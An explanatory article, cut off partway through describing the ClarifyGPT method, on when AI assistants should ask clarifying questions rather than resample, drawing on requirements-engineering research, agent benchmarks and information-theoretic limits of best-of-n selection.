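# When clarifying questions beat resampling for recovering what a user intended

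## Why an assistant can do what was said and miss what was meant

An AI assistant takes a request in ordinary language and returns a result, such as a two-line answer or a working program. It runs on a large language model, which generates text with some randomness, so the same request can produce different results. Some assistants also work as agents, a term that Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses for AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code or sending messages.

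People leave things out when they ask for something, and a colleague usually fills the gaps from shared knowledge or asks. An AI system can ask too, but unlike a colleague, it can also readily produce twenty versions of the work and submit one. Choosing between these two approaches requires a few definitions.

Intent is what the user wants the result to do, whether or not they said it. A reading is an interpretation that a request's wording allows. A request is underspecified when it allows two or more readings that lead to different results.

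Suppose a sales manager writes to an assistant on 10 June, "send me last quarter's sales totals". The company's financial year starts on 1 February, so the request could mean at least three things.

| Reading | Months | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Last calendar quarter | January to March | 0.6 |
| Last fiscal quarter | February to April | 0.3 |
| Last three full months | March to May | 0.1 |

The probabilities are invented and represent how likely each reading is before the assistant learns more about this manager. If the fiscal year began on 1 January, the calendar and fiscal readings would give the same figures, and nobody would need to tell them apart.

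### Two ways to send the wrong number

Suppose the manager meant the fiscal quarter, but the assistant correctly adds up sales for January, February and March. This is an intent error, a result that correctly carries out a reading the user did not mean. If the assistant counts refunds as sales, it makes a capability error, a mistake that leaves the total wrong whichever months the manager meant.

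The manager sees only a wrong number in either case. A more careful model would avoid the refund mistake, but even a model that never made a mistake and always chose the most likely reading would still send the number for the wrong months four times in ten.

The same problem occurs in programming. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a typical model writes code that keeps one copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. A user who wanted to remove every number that appears more than once would expect [1, 3, 4]. Because the code runs and looks right, this error is harder to catch than a crash.

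The line between the two kinds of error is not perfectly sharp, because a good model can find some of the missing information by itself. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents bug reports with the details removed. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the stronger models, searched the code at length and tried several fixes to make up for the gaps. The sales assistant could likewise open last year's reports. If they all follow the fiscal calendar, 0.3 is far too low, and an assistant that never looked has arguably made a capability error. The choice between asking and sampling should depend on the doubt that remains after a reasonable search.

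### Generating more, or asking

Resampling, also called best-of-n, means generating n answers to the same request and using a selector to choose which one to return. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes two common selectors. A vote groups the answers by their final result and returns the most frequent, on the theory that correct answers tend to recur. A scoring model scores every answer and returns the highest, so it can find a correct answer that appeared only once. A set of tests or the user can also be the selector. More samples raise the chance that at least one answer is correct, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) says this improves accuracy only if the candidates differ enough and the selector is reliable. Resampling works well against the refund mistake, because if most of twenty samples treat refunds properly,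 a vote discards the rest. On the question of which months to add up, though, the vote returns whatever most samples assumed, probably the calendar quarter. How common an assumption is among samples reflects the model and is only weak evidence of what this manager meant.

A clarifying question is a question to the user whose answer should change what the system does. "Calendar quarter or fiscal quarter?" qualifies, but "Is this for a meeting?" does so only if the answer would alter the figures. One answer may not be enough, because a manager who settles the months may still care whether the totals are by region or by product. In requirement refinement, the system rewrites the request over several rounds, using the user's answers, until it settles what matters. Lahiri describes a coding tool, TiCoder, that does this. It generates several candidate programs and small test cases, favouring cases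 on which the programs disagree, and asks the user to accept or reject each case. For the prompt "Find the shared elements from two lists", one such case pairs [1, 2, 2] with [2, 2, 3] and gives [2, 2] as the output. A user who rejects it shows that each shared element should appear once, and TiCoder drops the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the rate at which they judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The group was small and the tasks were benchmark exercises, so the gain may not be as large on large projects. TiCoder also shows that sampling and clarifying questions can work together, since the system uses samples to find the disagreement and the user then settles it.

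### The intent gap

Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. He proposes closing it by having AI systems translate informal requests into specifications, which are precise statements of what the program must do. A specification can range from a few tests to a set of logical formulas, and a machine can check the program against it.

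The difficulty now lies in checking the specification, and Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". In software testing, an oracle is a source for judging whether an output is right. Suppose the sales assistant writes down "the sum of all invoices dated 1 January to 31 March, less refunds" and then proves mathematically that its program computes exactly that. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that the manager wanted those months.

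*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by a slightly different argument. It treats intent as the set of all programs the user would accept, since there are usually many ways to do a job, and counts any program in that set as correct. Suppose the system has a perfect translator, which turns the user's description into the formal specification that matches it best. If that specification still differs from the intent, the description probably left something out, because otherwise the translator would have included it. Studying the description harder cannot reveal what is missing, and generating another hundred answers from it should not either, unless the system brings in evidence from elsewhere, such as the old sales reports.

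Automated tools can do a lot with a little input from the user, but they still need that input. Lahiri reports a specification for finding the common elements of two arrays. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated check found that a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The check relied on test cases with known correct outputs, which have to come from somebody who knows what the program is for.

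### Stand-ins for the user

If the user is the only one who can settle what they meant, an experiment on clarifying questions needs users. People are expensive to recruit and behave inconsistently, so most researchers use a simulated user, a language model that receives the full intent and answers questions in place of a person.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a typical set-up. They took 500 real issues, which are written reports of faults or wanted changes in software, and had OpenAI's model GPT-4o shorten each one. They then tested coding agents with the short issue and no questions, the short issue with questions, and the full issue. GPT-4o also played the user, answering questions only from the full issue and saying it did not have the information when the issue didn't contain it. When the agents were required to ask questions, all six models solved more issues than with the short version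 alone, with gains of up to 74%. None did as well as with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of that level and the weaker Llama 3.1 70B only 54%. Without a prompt to ask, the models mostly went ahead without asking anything.

The result is harder to interpret because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing. A person reporting a fault often would not know this, and an agent could find it out by searching. Deepseek-v2 solved 13% of the issues where it had obtained file locations and 5% of the others, which was worse than its score with no questions. Its gain from asking therefore came more from learning where to look in the code than from learning what the user intended. The strongest models seldom asked for file locations, so their gains are better evidence that questions help recover intent.

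A broader worry is that simulated users are easier to work with than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulated users played the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in as many as 77.8% with simulated users. Judging from the transcripts, this is probably because simulated customers often open with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a person might just type that they need help with a return. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played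 the user moved success rates by up to nine percentage points.

Researchers test their simulated users, but the tests can miss flaws. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately degraded simulated users in ten ways, such as swapping the goal or telling them to approve broken work. Three earlier evaluation methods detected five or six of the ten, and their combined scores favoured the users who approved broken work.

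Any bias in a comparison between asking and resampling most likely favours asking, because a simulated user has the answer ready and gives it at once. Even the human participants in the customer-service study played a customer from written instructions, so they knew what they were supposed to want. It is harder to get an answer from a manager who has never thought about which quarter "last quarter" means.

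### Cheap work and scarce attention

A misreading matters little when the wrong result takes only a few seconds to spot and redo, as is often the case. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, according to Anthropic's autonomy study. But the longest stretches, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and the study mentions systems of several agents that run by themselves for hours. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that one user message set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. By November 2026 the leading models could finish work that takes a person about a week, though the model may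 need far less time, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. A misreading of the opening message can now affect more work before anyone checks it. If an assistant takes the wrong quarter and then builds the charts, writes the commentary and emails the board, the manager has to spend a morning repairing the results of a single intent error.

Meanwhile, people read no faster than before. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken non-technical staff half the working week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that, according to the same research, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude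 sessions waiting for human input. Anthropic makes these agents and uses them more heavily than almost anyone, so other workplaces probably lag well behind. The 80% also includes waiting for every kind of input, not just answers to clarifying questions. When Anthropic examined why Claude Code stopped on its own, 35% of stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

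When a user's attention is scarce, that favors resampling, which uses computing time instead, as long as something other than the user can select the right output. If the manager has to open twenty spreadsheets to find the one with the right months, a one-line question would have been less trouble, even if it had sat unread for an hour.

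## What kinds of information a request leaves out

An assistant that is unsure what "last quarter" means can think harder, search the company's files, ask the manager or prepare two versions. The right choice depends on what information is missing and who, if anyone, has it. Requirements engineers, who work out what software should do before anyone builds it, have studied this problem in written documents and in conversations with customers.

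### Words that allow several readings

*From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) is a handbook for people who write requirements or legal contracts. It distinguishes four types of linguistic ambiguity and treats vagueness as closely related.

| Type | Source of the doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word has several meanings | "Bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river |
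| Syntactic | A phrase has several grammatical structures | In "young man and woman", the woman may or may not be young |
| Semantic | The grammar is clear but the logic is not | "All linguists prefer a theory" can mean one shared theory or a different one each |
| Pragmatic | The meaning depends on context | In "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze", "they" could be the trucks or the roads |
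| Vagueness | The word has no clear boundary | "Fast response time", with no number of seconds |

"Last quarter" is mainly a pragmatic ambiguity, because people read it differently depending on what they know about the company. Nair and Anish (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, give the similar example of a system that must report "real-time" figures on how its servers are doing. A system administrator might expect an update every minute, a software engineer might think of milliseconds, and a business manager might be happy with once a day.

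Berry and colleagues distinguish all of this from generality. "Sue is visiting her cousin" doesn't specify whether the cousin is male or female, but readers can understand the sentence without knowing. A request for "a chart" is general in the same way, since it doesn't specify the colours and most users would accept any sensible ones. An assistant that treated every open detail as a gap would ask many unnecessary questions.

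Better wording fixes only some of these problems, because it can't supply missing information. The handbook borrows an example from Gause and Weinberg, two earlier writers on requirements, who imagined a request for a way to protect a small group of people from a hostile environment. An igloo, a Bavarian castle and a space station would all satisfy it. "Small group" is vague, but the larger problem is that the request doesn't specify a budget or size, or describe the environment.

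Readers may also fail to notice that anything is missing. In another of the handbook's examples, a requirement told engineers to shut off some pumps if the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level could be the average over those four seconds, the median, the root mean square (an average that gives extra weight to high values) or the minimum. The engineers assumed the minimum. But the tank had large, fast waves, so the water could keep dipping below 100 metres while the tank was dangerously full, and the pumps would keep running. Berry and colleagues admit that they made the same assumption, because the text they read didn't mention waves and all four readings give the same result in still water.

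Many intent errors begin with unconscious disambiguation, in which a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one. The engineers had no reason to ask a question because they saw only one meaning.

### When readers agree and when they split

Most ambiguous sentences do no harm. In *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (2011), Yang, de Roeck and colleagues call an ambiguity innocuous if readers interpret it the same way and nocuous if they interpret it differently. They collected 200 uses of pronouns such as "it" and "their" from 11 requirements documents and asked 38 computing professionals what the pronouns referred to, with at least 13 people judging each case. In "A prototype exists for this process and it will be examined for reuse", "it" could refer to the process, but every reader chose the prototype. In "The MANUAL schema models the system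 behavior when it is in manual override mode", seven readers chose the schema and six chose the behaviour.

A developer who chose the majority reading of the schema would still disagree with nearly half the readers, and would have no reason to suspect it, because people notice only their own reading. Yang and colleagues therefore built a tool that warns the writer about such sentences instead of picking the most likely meaning. They also concluded that ambiguity depends on both the text and its readers. A sentence that is harmless among engineers on the same project may mislead the person who translates the user manual.

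Counting readers only shows whether they agree with each other, and they can all agree on a reading the writer didn't intend. The pump engineers and the people who wrote the handbook would all have chosen the minimum water level, so the ambiguity would have been classed as innocuous.

### What an analyst notices in conversation

It is easier to see how misreadings arise in an interview, because the customer is there to correct them. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, simulated 34 interviews in which customers described software they wanted built. Eleven of the customers were experts in fields such as art history, agronomy and medicine, and seven were software engineers. Ferrari, who had studied ambiguity in written requirements, played the analyst in every interview. From his notes and the recordings, the researchers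 identified 232 fragments of speech that he had found ambiguous.

In their account, understanding takes two steps. The analyst interprets the customer's words, then checks whether that interpretation fits what he already knows about the customer's goals, the earlier requirements, the field of work and the system he is starting to picture. The result falls into one of four categories, depending on what happens at each step.

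Unclarity occurs when the analyst finds no meaning in what a customer says, or none that fits. One customer wanted an app that changes the colour of a wall on screen "taking light into account", which turned out to mean preserving the differences in shade across the wall. Multiple understanding occurs when several meanings fit. A customer who wanted to show members of parliament what was happening in "specific areas" meant regions, but the phrase could also have meant topics.

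In incorrect disambiguation, the analyst settles on the wrong meaning. A customer wanted an automatic baby swing with "something that can change". Ferrari assumed this meant the rocking speed, and learned that it meant the direction only when the customer later described the controls. In correct disambiguation, the listener settles on the right meaning, as when someone mentions going to the bank to open an account and nobody thinks of a river. The researchers never caught an instance of this, because the conversation carries on without interruption.

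The kinds of ambiguity varied with the customer. With software engineers, the analyst could not interpret 24% of the ambiguous fragments at all, and another 24% had several plausible meanings. With the other experts, he could not interpret 30%, often because of technical terms, and another 21% conflicted with his understanding of their field. Misreadings that he discovered only later in the conversation made up 1% of cases with software engineers and 7% with the other experts. The true shares must be higher, because misreadings that went undiscovered could not be counted.

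Ferrari and colleagues warn that these numbers are "merely informative". They derived the categories from the same fragments they then counted, and did the counting themselves. They also held most of the expert interviews after drafting the categories, when the analyst was more alert to misreadings.

The causes they found are more useful than the percentages. Some fragments contained the vague words and loose pronouns that automatic checkers look for, but most were unclear because of the context, especially what the analyst knew or assumed. One customer, describing an app for sorting rubbish, said you would not be fined for failing to recycle something the town had not marked as recyclable. The wording was clear, but the sentence puzzled the analyst because he had never heard of fines for recycling mistakes. He then learned that the customer's town imposed them.

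### Tacit knowledge

The fines are an example of tacit knowledge, relevant knowledge that the customer has but does not pass on. People leave it out because it seems obvious or unimportant, or is hard to put into words. An art historian who wanted software to help identify who painted a picture did not mention that many of the photographs he needed existed only on paper. The analyst learned this by asking whether the files were in .jpg or .tiff format.

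Ferrari and colleagues argue that noticing an ambiguity helps to uncover tacit knowledge, and call it a "conversational picklock". When the analyst asks about a confusing phrase, the answer contains more than the phrase's meaning. One customer wanted an app that showed both the waiting time for a bus and the bus's location. The analyst couldn't see the point of the second feature, so he asked. The customer wanted to know whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, to decide whether to travel some other way. Nobody had mentioned this goal, and it could change the design of the whole app.

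The researchers themselves judged that only 9% of the ambiguities with software engineers and 4% of those with other experts led to nothing new. The software engineers mostly revealed unstated requirements, and the other experts mostly revealed facts about their field. But an ambiguity helps only if somebody notices it, and people overlook many of them.

Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Interview Review*, tested how many ambiguities analysts miss when they interview a customer. In pairs, 42 students at an American and an Australian university held 21 interviews about ideas for mobile apps. Each analyst then listened to a recording of their own interview, as did a student from another pair, and both noted every point at which they would have wanted to ask the customer something. The analysts had noticed only 32% of all the ambiguities during the interview, and the listeners found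 the other 68% in review. The ambiguities that both listeners found in review made up just 5% of the total.

An earlier pilot had similar results. In a 2017 paper by Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues, also titled *Interview Review*, two experienced listeners reviewed ten interviews conducted by student analysts and found 82 ambiguities. The students had shown no sign of noticing 46% of them.

These percentages count questions that someone might have asked, which is a looser standard than counting misunderstandings that would have spoiled the app. The analysts were beginners, and nobody asked the customers afterward whether the extra questions would have changed anything. Training may matter too. At the American university, where the teaching had put more emphasis on ambiguity, 35% of the ambiguities were ones that only the analyst caught, during the interview, compared with 8% at the Australian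 university.

An AI assistant can reread a written request before starting work, which should help it notice gaps that a hurried reader would miss. Rereading helps less when the assistant doesn't know the fact that would make it suspect something is missing.

### Goal, input, constraint and context

The interview categories describe how a listener goes wrong, but an agent about to start a long job also needs to know which part of its instructions is missing. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this by taking complete tasks in office work, software repair and online tool use from three existing benchmarks and removing one or two details from each task. They sorted the missing details into four types, based on a study of what made agents fail on 33 office tasks.

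One task is to work out April's pay from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The goal is what the agent should produce, here a spreadsheet of each employee's total earnings. The input is where the material comes from, such as the name and location of the attendance file. A constraint is a rule for doing the work, such as rounding to two decimal places. Context is the background needed to interpret the request, such as the company paying time and a half after 40 hours. In the sales manager's request, the missing months are a constraint, and the company's financial calendar, which might determine them, is context.

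Some missing details hardly matter, but it's difficult to tell which from the wording alone. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents several times on each shortened task and classified the missing details by the results. They call a missing detail outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed but the attempts end in different states, and benign if the agent reliably fills it in and succeeds.

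In tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, the effect of missing information depended heavily on whether the gap was outcome-critical, divergent or benign. With full instructions, the model succeeded at least once in three attempts on every online-tool task. With an outcome-critical gap, it did so on 14% of tasks without asking questions and on 70% when it could question a simulated user. The corresponding figures were 73% and 77% for divergent gaps, and 90% and 100% for benign gaps. The rates without questions are also the best that resampling three times could achieve, since they assume a selector that always finds the right answer if one of the attempts produced it.

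The 14% is low partly because the researchers put tasks in that class when agents kept failing them. The rise to 70% is better evidence that the missing detail was the obstacle. Asking did little for the other two classes. With GPT-5.2, the success rate on benign gaps fell from 95% to 85% when the model could ask, but there were only 20 benign tasks, so the drop amounts to two tasks.

Replacing a detail with vague wording can lower a model's success rate more than deleting the detail. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6% of the time when the researchers deleted details, and 19.2% when they replaced them with vague phrases such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase often leads to a confident guess, while a missing detail is easier to notice.

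The benchmark excludes requests that still seem complete after a detail is removed. For example, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users if it loses its age range. Pu and colleagues treat such cases as new tasks, and discarded 18 of the 233 candidates for the office set for this reason. That makes sense for a test of whether agents notice missing information. In practice, though, an agent that returned every user would be making an intent error, which is especially hard to prevent because nothing in the request looks incomplete.

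### Where the answer can be found

LHAW also includes a rough way to decide which gaps deserve attention. A language model gives each detail two scores, each of which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly a wrong value would damage the result. Guessability is how well the agent could recover the right value by itself, with 1 for something obvious, 0.5 for something it could discover and 0 for something a person has to tell it. The researchers rank the details by

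priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

Using the wrong attendance file would ruin the payroll, but the agent could find the right one by listing the folder's contents, so the file's name scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The exact name the user wants for the finished spreadsheet scores 1 if it is impossible to guess and a wrong name counts as failure. An obvious detail scores 0 however much depends on it. Because the scores are a model's estimates, the researchers then tested the gaps by running agents.

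Every LHAW task started out complete, so the scale has no category for details that nobody has decided yet, though real requests often have such gaps. The information needed to fill a gap can therefore be in the request itself, in material the agent can search, or in the user's head, or it may not exist yet.

If the answer is in the request, or follows from it with ordinary knowledge, the assistant should reason it out. The sales manager wrote on 10 June, so "last quarter" can't mean April to June, which isn't over. Anyone who knows that roads freeze can work out what the trucks should treat and when. In one LHAW task, the researchers deleted the instruction to calculate total earnings but left in the request for a column called "Total Earnings". They list "What calculation should I perform with the attendance and salary data?" as the question to expect, but a careful reader probably wouldn't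 need to ask it.

Missing context was often recoverable in this way. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 92% of the online-tool tasks that lacked context, compared with 37% to 42% for the other three kinds of missing information, and being able to ask questions did not help. However, only about a dozen tasks lacked context, and a company's private jargon would be harder to work out than most of the context missing from benchmark tasks.

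If the answer is in files or past work, the assistant should look it up. In Nair and Anish's method, a language model picks out doubtful terms in a requirement and writes a question about each. The system first tries to answer these questions from the rest of the specification. If that fails, it compares answers drawn from three collections of Wikipedia articles, which stand in for readers with different amounts of background knowledge. Where the answers differ, it flags the requirement and proposes a clearer version for a human analyst to check. The analyst is needed because what this customer wants from "real-time" can't be found in an encyclopedia, which gives only the term's usual meaning. In a trial on two specifications, the best model found about three quarters of the ambiguities.

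Looking something up can also be better than asking, because users are the authority on what they want but not necessarily on the regulations they work under. One of Ferrari's customers, a mechanical engineer at a public research institute, wanted software to help him buy components and said that a new rule required him to request an offer from every seller. The analyst doubted that this was possible and asked about it. The engineer did not know what the rule actually said, so someone had to find the text or a person who knew it.

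Search can also fail to recover what the user wants. Old sales reports show which calendar the company used before, but the manager may want a different one this time. In LHAW's online-tool tasks, missing details about inputs often couldn't be discovered in practice. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 41% of the tasks missing such a detail when it couldn't ask about it, and on 84% when it could. If a short search finds nothing, or finds several files that fit equally well, the model should ask.

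Asking is the first remedy when the missing information is in the user's head, as goals, personal preferences and most tacit knowledge usually are. The user's answer may not be one of the options offered. When an analyst asked a customer whether an app should contain its own social network or connect to existing ones, the customer said both. Questions about the goal should come before the work starts, because *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that the answers lose most of their value after the first tenth of a job.

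Sometimes the user has not decided what they want. A physician told Ferrari, the analyst, that general practitioners were sending too many patients to dermatologists, and the two agreed that the software should reduce these visits. Later the physician complained that general practitioners prescribed the wrong drugs. When Ferrari pointed out that this was a different problem, the physician hesitated for ten seconds, then said the main aim was to help general practitioners recognise serious conditions. They had already discussed the goal, and his earlier answer had sounded settled. By the researchers' count, 16% of the ambiguities with software engineers and 12% of those with other experts revealed something neither side had known.

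In such cases the assistant should show the user something concrete. A manager who has no opinion on whether sales totals should be by region or by product may form one after seeing both. The interviews offer only indirect support for this, because the researchers had ruled out drawings, but Ferrari often felt that a simple diagram would have helped reveal what was missing. The physician changed his mind without seeing anything, so pointing out a contradiction can also work.

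Leaving a gap open may also be reasonable. Berry and colleagues cite other requirements researchers who argue that some ambiguity is useful early in a project, because settling every detail too soon closes off choices that people will understand better later. An assistant can likewise leave a detail open if it does not affect the next few steps and is easy to change.

The table gives a first remedy for each type of gap. These remedies apply only to gaps that could change the result; the assistant can proceed without resolving the others.

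| Type of gap | Where the answer usually is | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording that the context settles | The request itself | Reason |
| Missing context, such as a company's financial calendar | General knowledge or company documents | Reason, then look up |
| Missing input, such as which file to use | Files and past work | Look up, and ask if several fit |
| Missing constraint, such as a spending limit | A written rule, or the user's head | Look up, then ask |
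| Missing goal | The user's head | Ask before starting |
| A preference the user has not formed | Nowhere yet | Show alternatives |

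## What more samples can recover and what they reveal

Resampling only repeats the attempt, whereas reasoning, searching, asking and showing alternatives can each supply information that a request lacks. Resampling can still help because repeated attempts differ. How much it helps depends on how often the model tries each reading of the request and on who or what picks the answer to return.

### The chance that at least one sample fits

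Suppose a single sample has a chance q of being what the user wanted. It misses with probability 1 − q, and n independent samples all miss with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one of them fits is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calls this coverage. If q is 0.05, coverage is 0.64 with twenty samples and 0.99 with a hundred. The formula treats the samples as independent, which is reasonable when the system sends the same request to the same model many times without showing it the earlier answers.

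A request with several readings needs a separate q for each. Let P(r) be the probability that the user meant reading r, and q_r the chance that one sample fits that reading. The chance that the right answer is somewhere among the samples is then an average over the readings:

sum over r of P(r) × (1 − (1 − q_r)^n).

P(r) depends on the people who send such requests, while q_r depends on the model, and the two can be far apart. Suppose the sales assistant adds up the calendar quarter in 95% of samples, the fiscal quarter in 5%, and never the last three full months. Assume for now that its arithmetic is always right. Twenty samples will almost certainly include the calendar total and will include the fiscal total with probability 0.64, so the chance that the manager's total is among them is

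0.60 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.64 + 0.10 × 0 ≈ 0.79.

A manager who opens all twenty files and recognises the right one succeeds at that rate. Voting does worse because it almost always picks the calendar quarter.

| Samples | Success with a majority vote | Success if the manager picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Even with a million samples the manager could not get past 0.90, because the model never produces the third reading.

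Real models show a similar pattern on short programs. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested three models on 378 tasks from MBPP, a set of beginners' Python problems, using deliberately ambiguous descriptions from an earlier study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 44.0% of the tasks with one sample. With 25 samples, it produced at least one correct program on 52.1%, the most a perfect selector could have achieved. With the original descriptions, it solved 79.7% with a single sample. For this model, restoring the original descriptions raised the solve rate by more than four times as much as 24 extra samples could. Qwen3-32B gained the most from resampling, going from 39.0% to 54.8%, but it solved 76.5% with one sample from the original descriptions.

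### Why a selector cannot work out what the user meant

Call the reading the user has in mind U, the request R and the returned answer Y. The user writes R with U in mind, and the system then produces Y from R:

U → R → Y.

Once R is fixed, Y depends only on the model and on chance. A result from information theory called the data-processing inequality applies to any chain of this kind:

I(U; Y) ≤ I(U; R).

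I(U; R) is the mutual information between the intended reading and the request, or how many bits of uncertainty about U disappear once R is known. The inequality means that no processing of the request, including generating a thousand answers and comparing them, can add information about what the user meant. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) uses the same chain to explain why spelling out each part of an intent in the prompt helps, although it doesn't measure any of the quantities.

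The limit on the success rate follows from a short calculation. Given the request, the returned reading and the intended reading are independent, so

P(Y = U) = sum over r of P(r) × P(the selector returns r) ≤ the largest P(r).

The sum is a weighted average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it can't exceed 0.6. A selector that always returns the calendar quarter reaches 0.6, and no selector can do better without other evidence. If the assistant opens last year's reports, Y no longer depends on the request alone, and the probabilities in the formula change to reflect the evidence in them.

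*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) derives a lower limit on error from how many bits a prompt conveys about the task. The bound resembles Fano's inequality, a standard result. If there are K equally likely readings and the request conveys at most B bits about which one is meant, the error rate is at least 1 − (B + 1)/log2(K). With eight readings and a request that conveys one bit, the system must be wrong at least a third of the time. More training data can't remove this error, because the prompt lacks the information needed to identify the intended reading.

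According to *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), a model given an underspecified request fills the gap with whatever the average user would most likely want. Larger models predict the average user better, but that doesn't help someone who differs from the average. The paper cites earlier experiments in which stronger models scored higher overall but lost about the same proportion of their score as weaker ones when requests were underspecified. Its conclusion that scaling can't solve the problem holds only for a model that can't look for evidence outside the conversation.

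A selector can still remove capability errors. Suppose one sample in five counts refunds as sales, whichever months it covers. A single sample is then right with probability 0.585 × 0.8, or about 0.47. A selector that catches every refund mistake and returns the calendar quarter raises this to 0.60. It can catch these mistakes without knowing which months this manager had in mind.

A user who picks an answer adds information about U, in effect by answering a question. Choosing one of n answers conveys at most log2(n) bits, or about 4.3 bits for twenty answers. But if the twenty spreadsheets contain only two different totals, the manager's choice conveys at most one bit, the same as a reply to "Calendar quarter or fiscal quarter?", and requires opening more files.

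### Votes, scoring models and tests

A majority vote among twenty samples nearly always avoids the refund mistakes, because 76% of samples give the correct calendar total. But for a manager who meant the fiscal quarter, voting is worse than taking a single sample. One sample has a 5% chance of covering the right months, and voting reduces that chance to almost zero.

How well a scoring model does depends on how reliably it recognises correct answers. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a checker accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. If each sample is correct with probability p, a sample is both accepted and correct with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). With n samples, the chance of returning a correct answer is

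(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The second factor approaches 1 as n grows, leaving a/s as the ceiling. Suppose 80% of samples treat refunds properly, and the checker accepts 90% of those totals and 10% of the rest. The ceiling is then 0.72/0.74, or 97%. Now suppose refunds are not an issue, but the manager meant the fiscal quarter and only 5% of samples cover it. The sums are correct for both quarters, so the checker accepts them equally often. That makes t equal to f, and the ceiling is 5% however many samples the system generates.

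Taking the majority of several verdicts from the checker on each answer makes matters worse when it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones will, after enough votes, accept nearly all of both and no longer separate them. Repeated verdicts also have limited value against ordinary mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested a checker on mathematical proofs, allowing it to reject at most 5% of correct solutions, and measured the share of wrong ones it caught. For one model, going from 16 verdicts to 64 lowered that share from 41.4% to 39.7% on one set of problems and left it at 35.6% on the other.

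*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that an answer that passes a check only after many failures deserves particular suspicion. If a check passes every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, and half the samples are correct, only about 2% of the passing answers are wrong. If one sample in a hundred is correct, about two thirds of the passing answers are wrong. Large sampling budgets go to the hardest requests, where this problem is worst.

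*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, can miss unusual cases, although most studies of best-of-n assume an accurate checker. A test's pass-or-fail result may therefore seem more objective than a score without being reliable. Tests are especially likely to miss a choice that the request leaves open. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) gives the example of a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius, where the request doesn't settle what should happen if the radius is negative. A test with a radius of 3.5 gives the same volume either way. A radius of −2 is a separating input, a concrete case on which two readings give different results, because one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51.

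Mitsui built 40 small tasks with one open choice each and wrote two reference programs per task that resolved the choice differently. Three models then generated 600 sets of tests from the requests. In 42.7% of the sets (31.0% to 49.5% depending on the model), no test separated the two programs. Even a test that separates them may not help, because the model that writes it must also decide the expected result from the request alone. If the test requires an error for a negative radius and the user wanted a number, it will reject the correct programs.

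### How ClarifyGPT uses disagreement

Samples might show that a request has several readings even if they can't show which one the user meant. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a six-step method for deciding when a coding assistant should ask a question.

1. A language model writes some inputs for the requested program, including awkward ones.
2. The system makes many more inputs by small changes suited to the type of data, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
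3. The model writes several programs from the same request.
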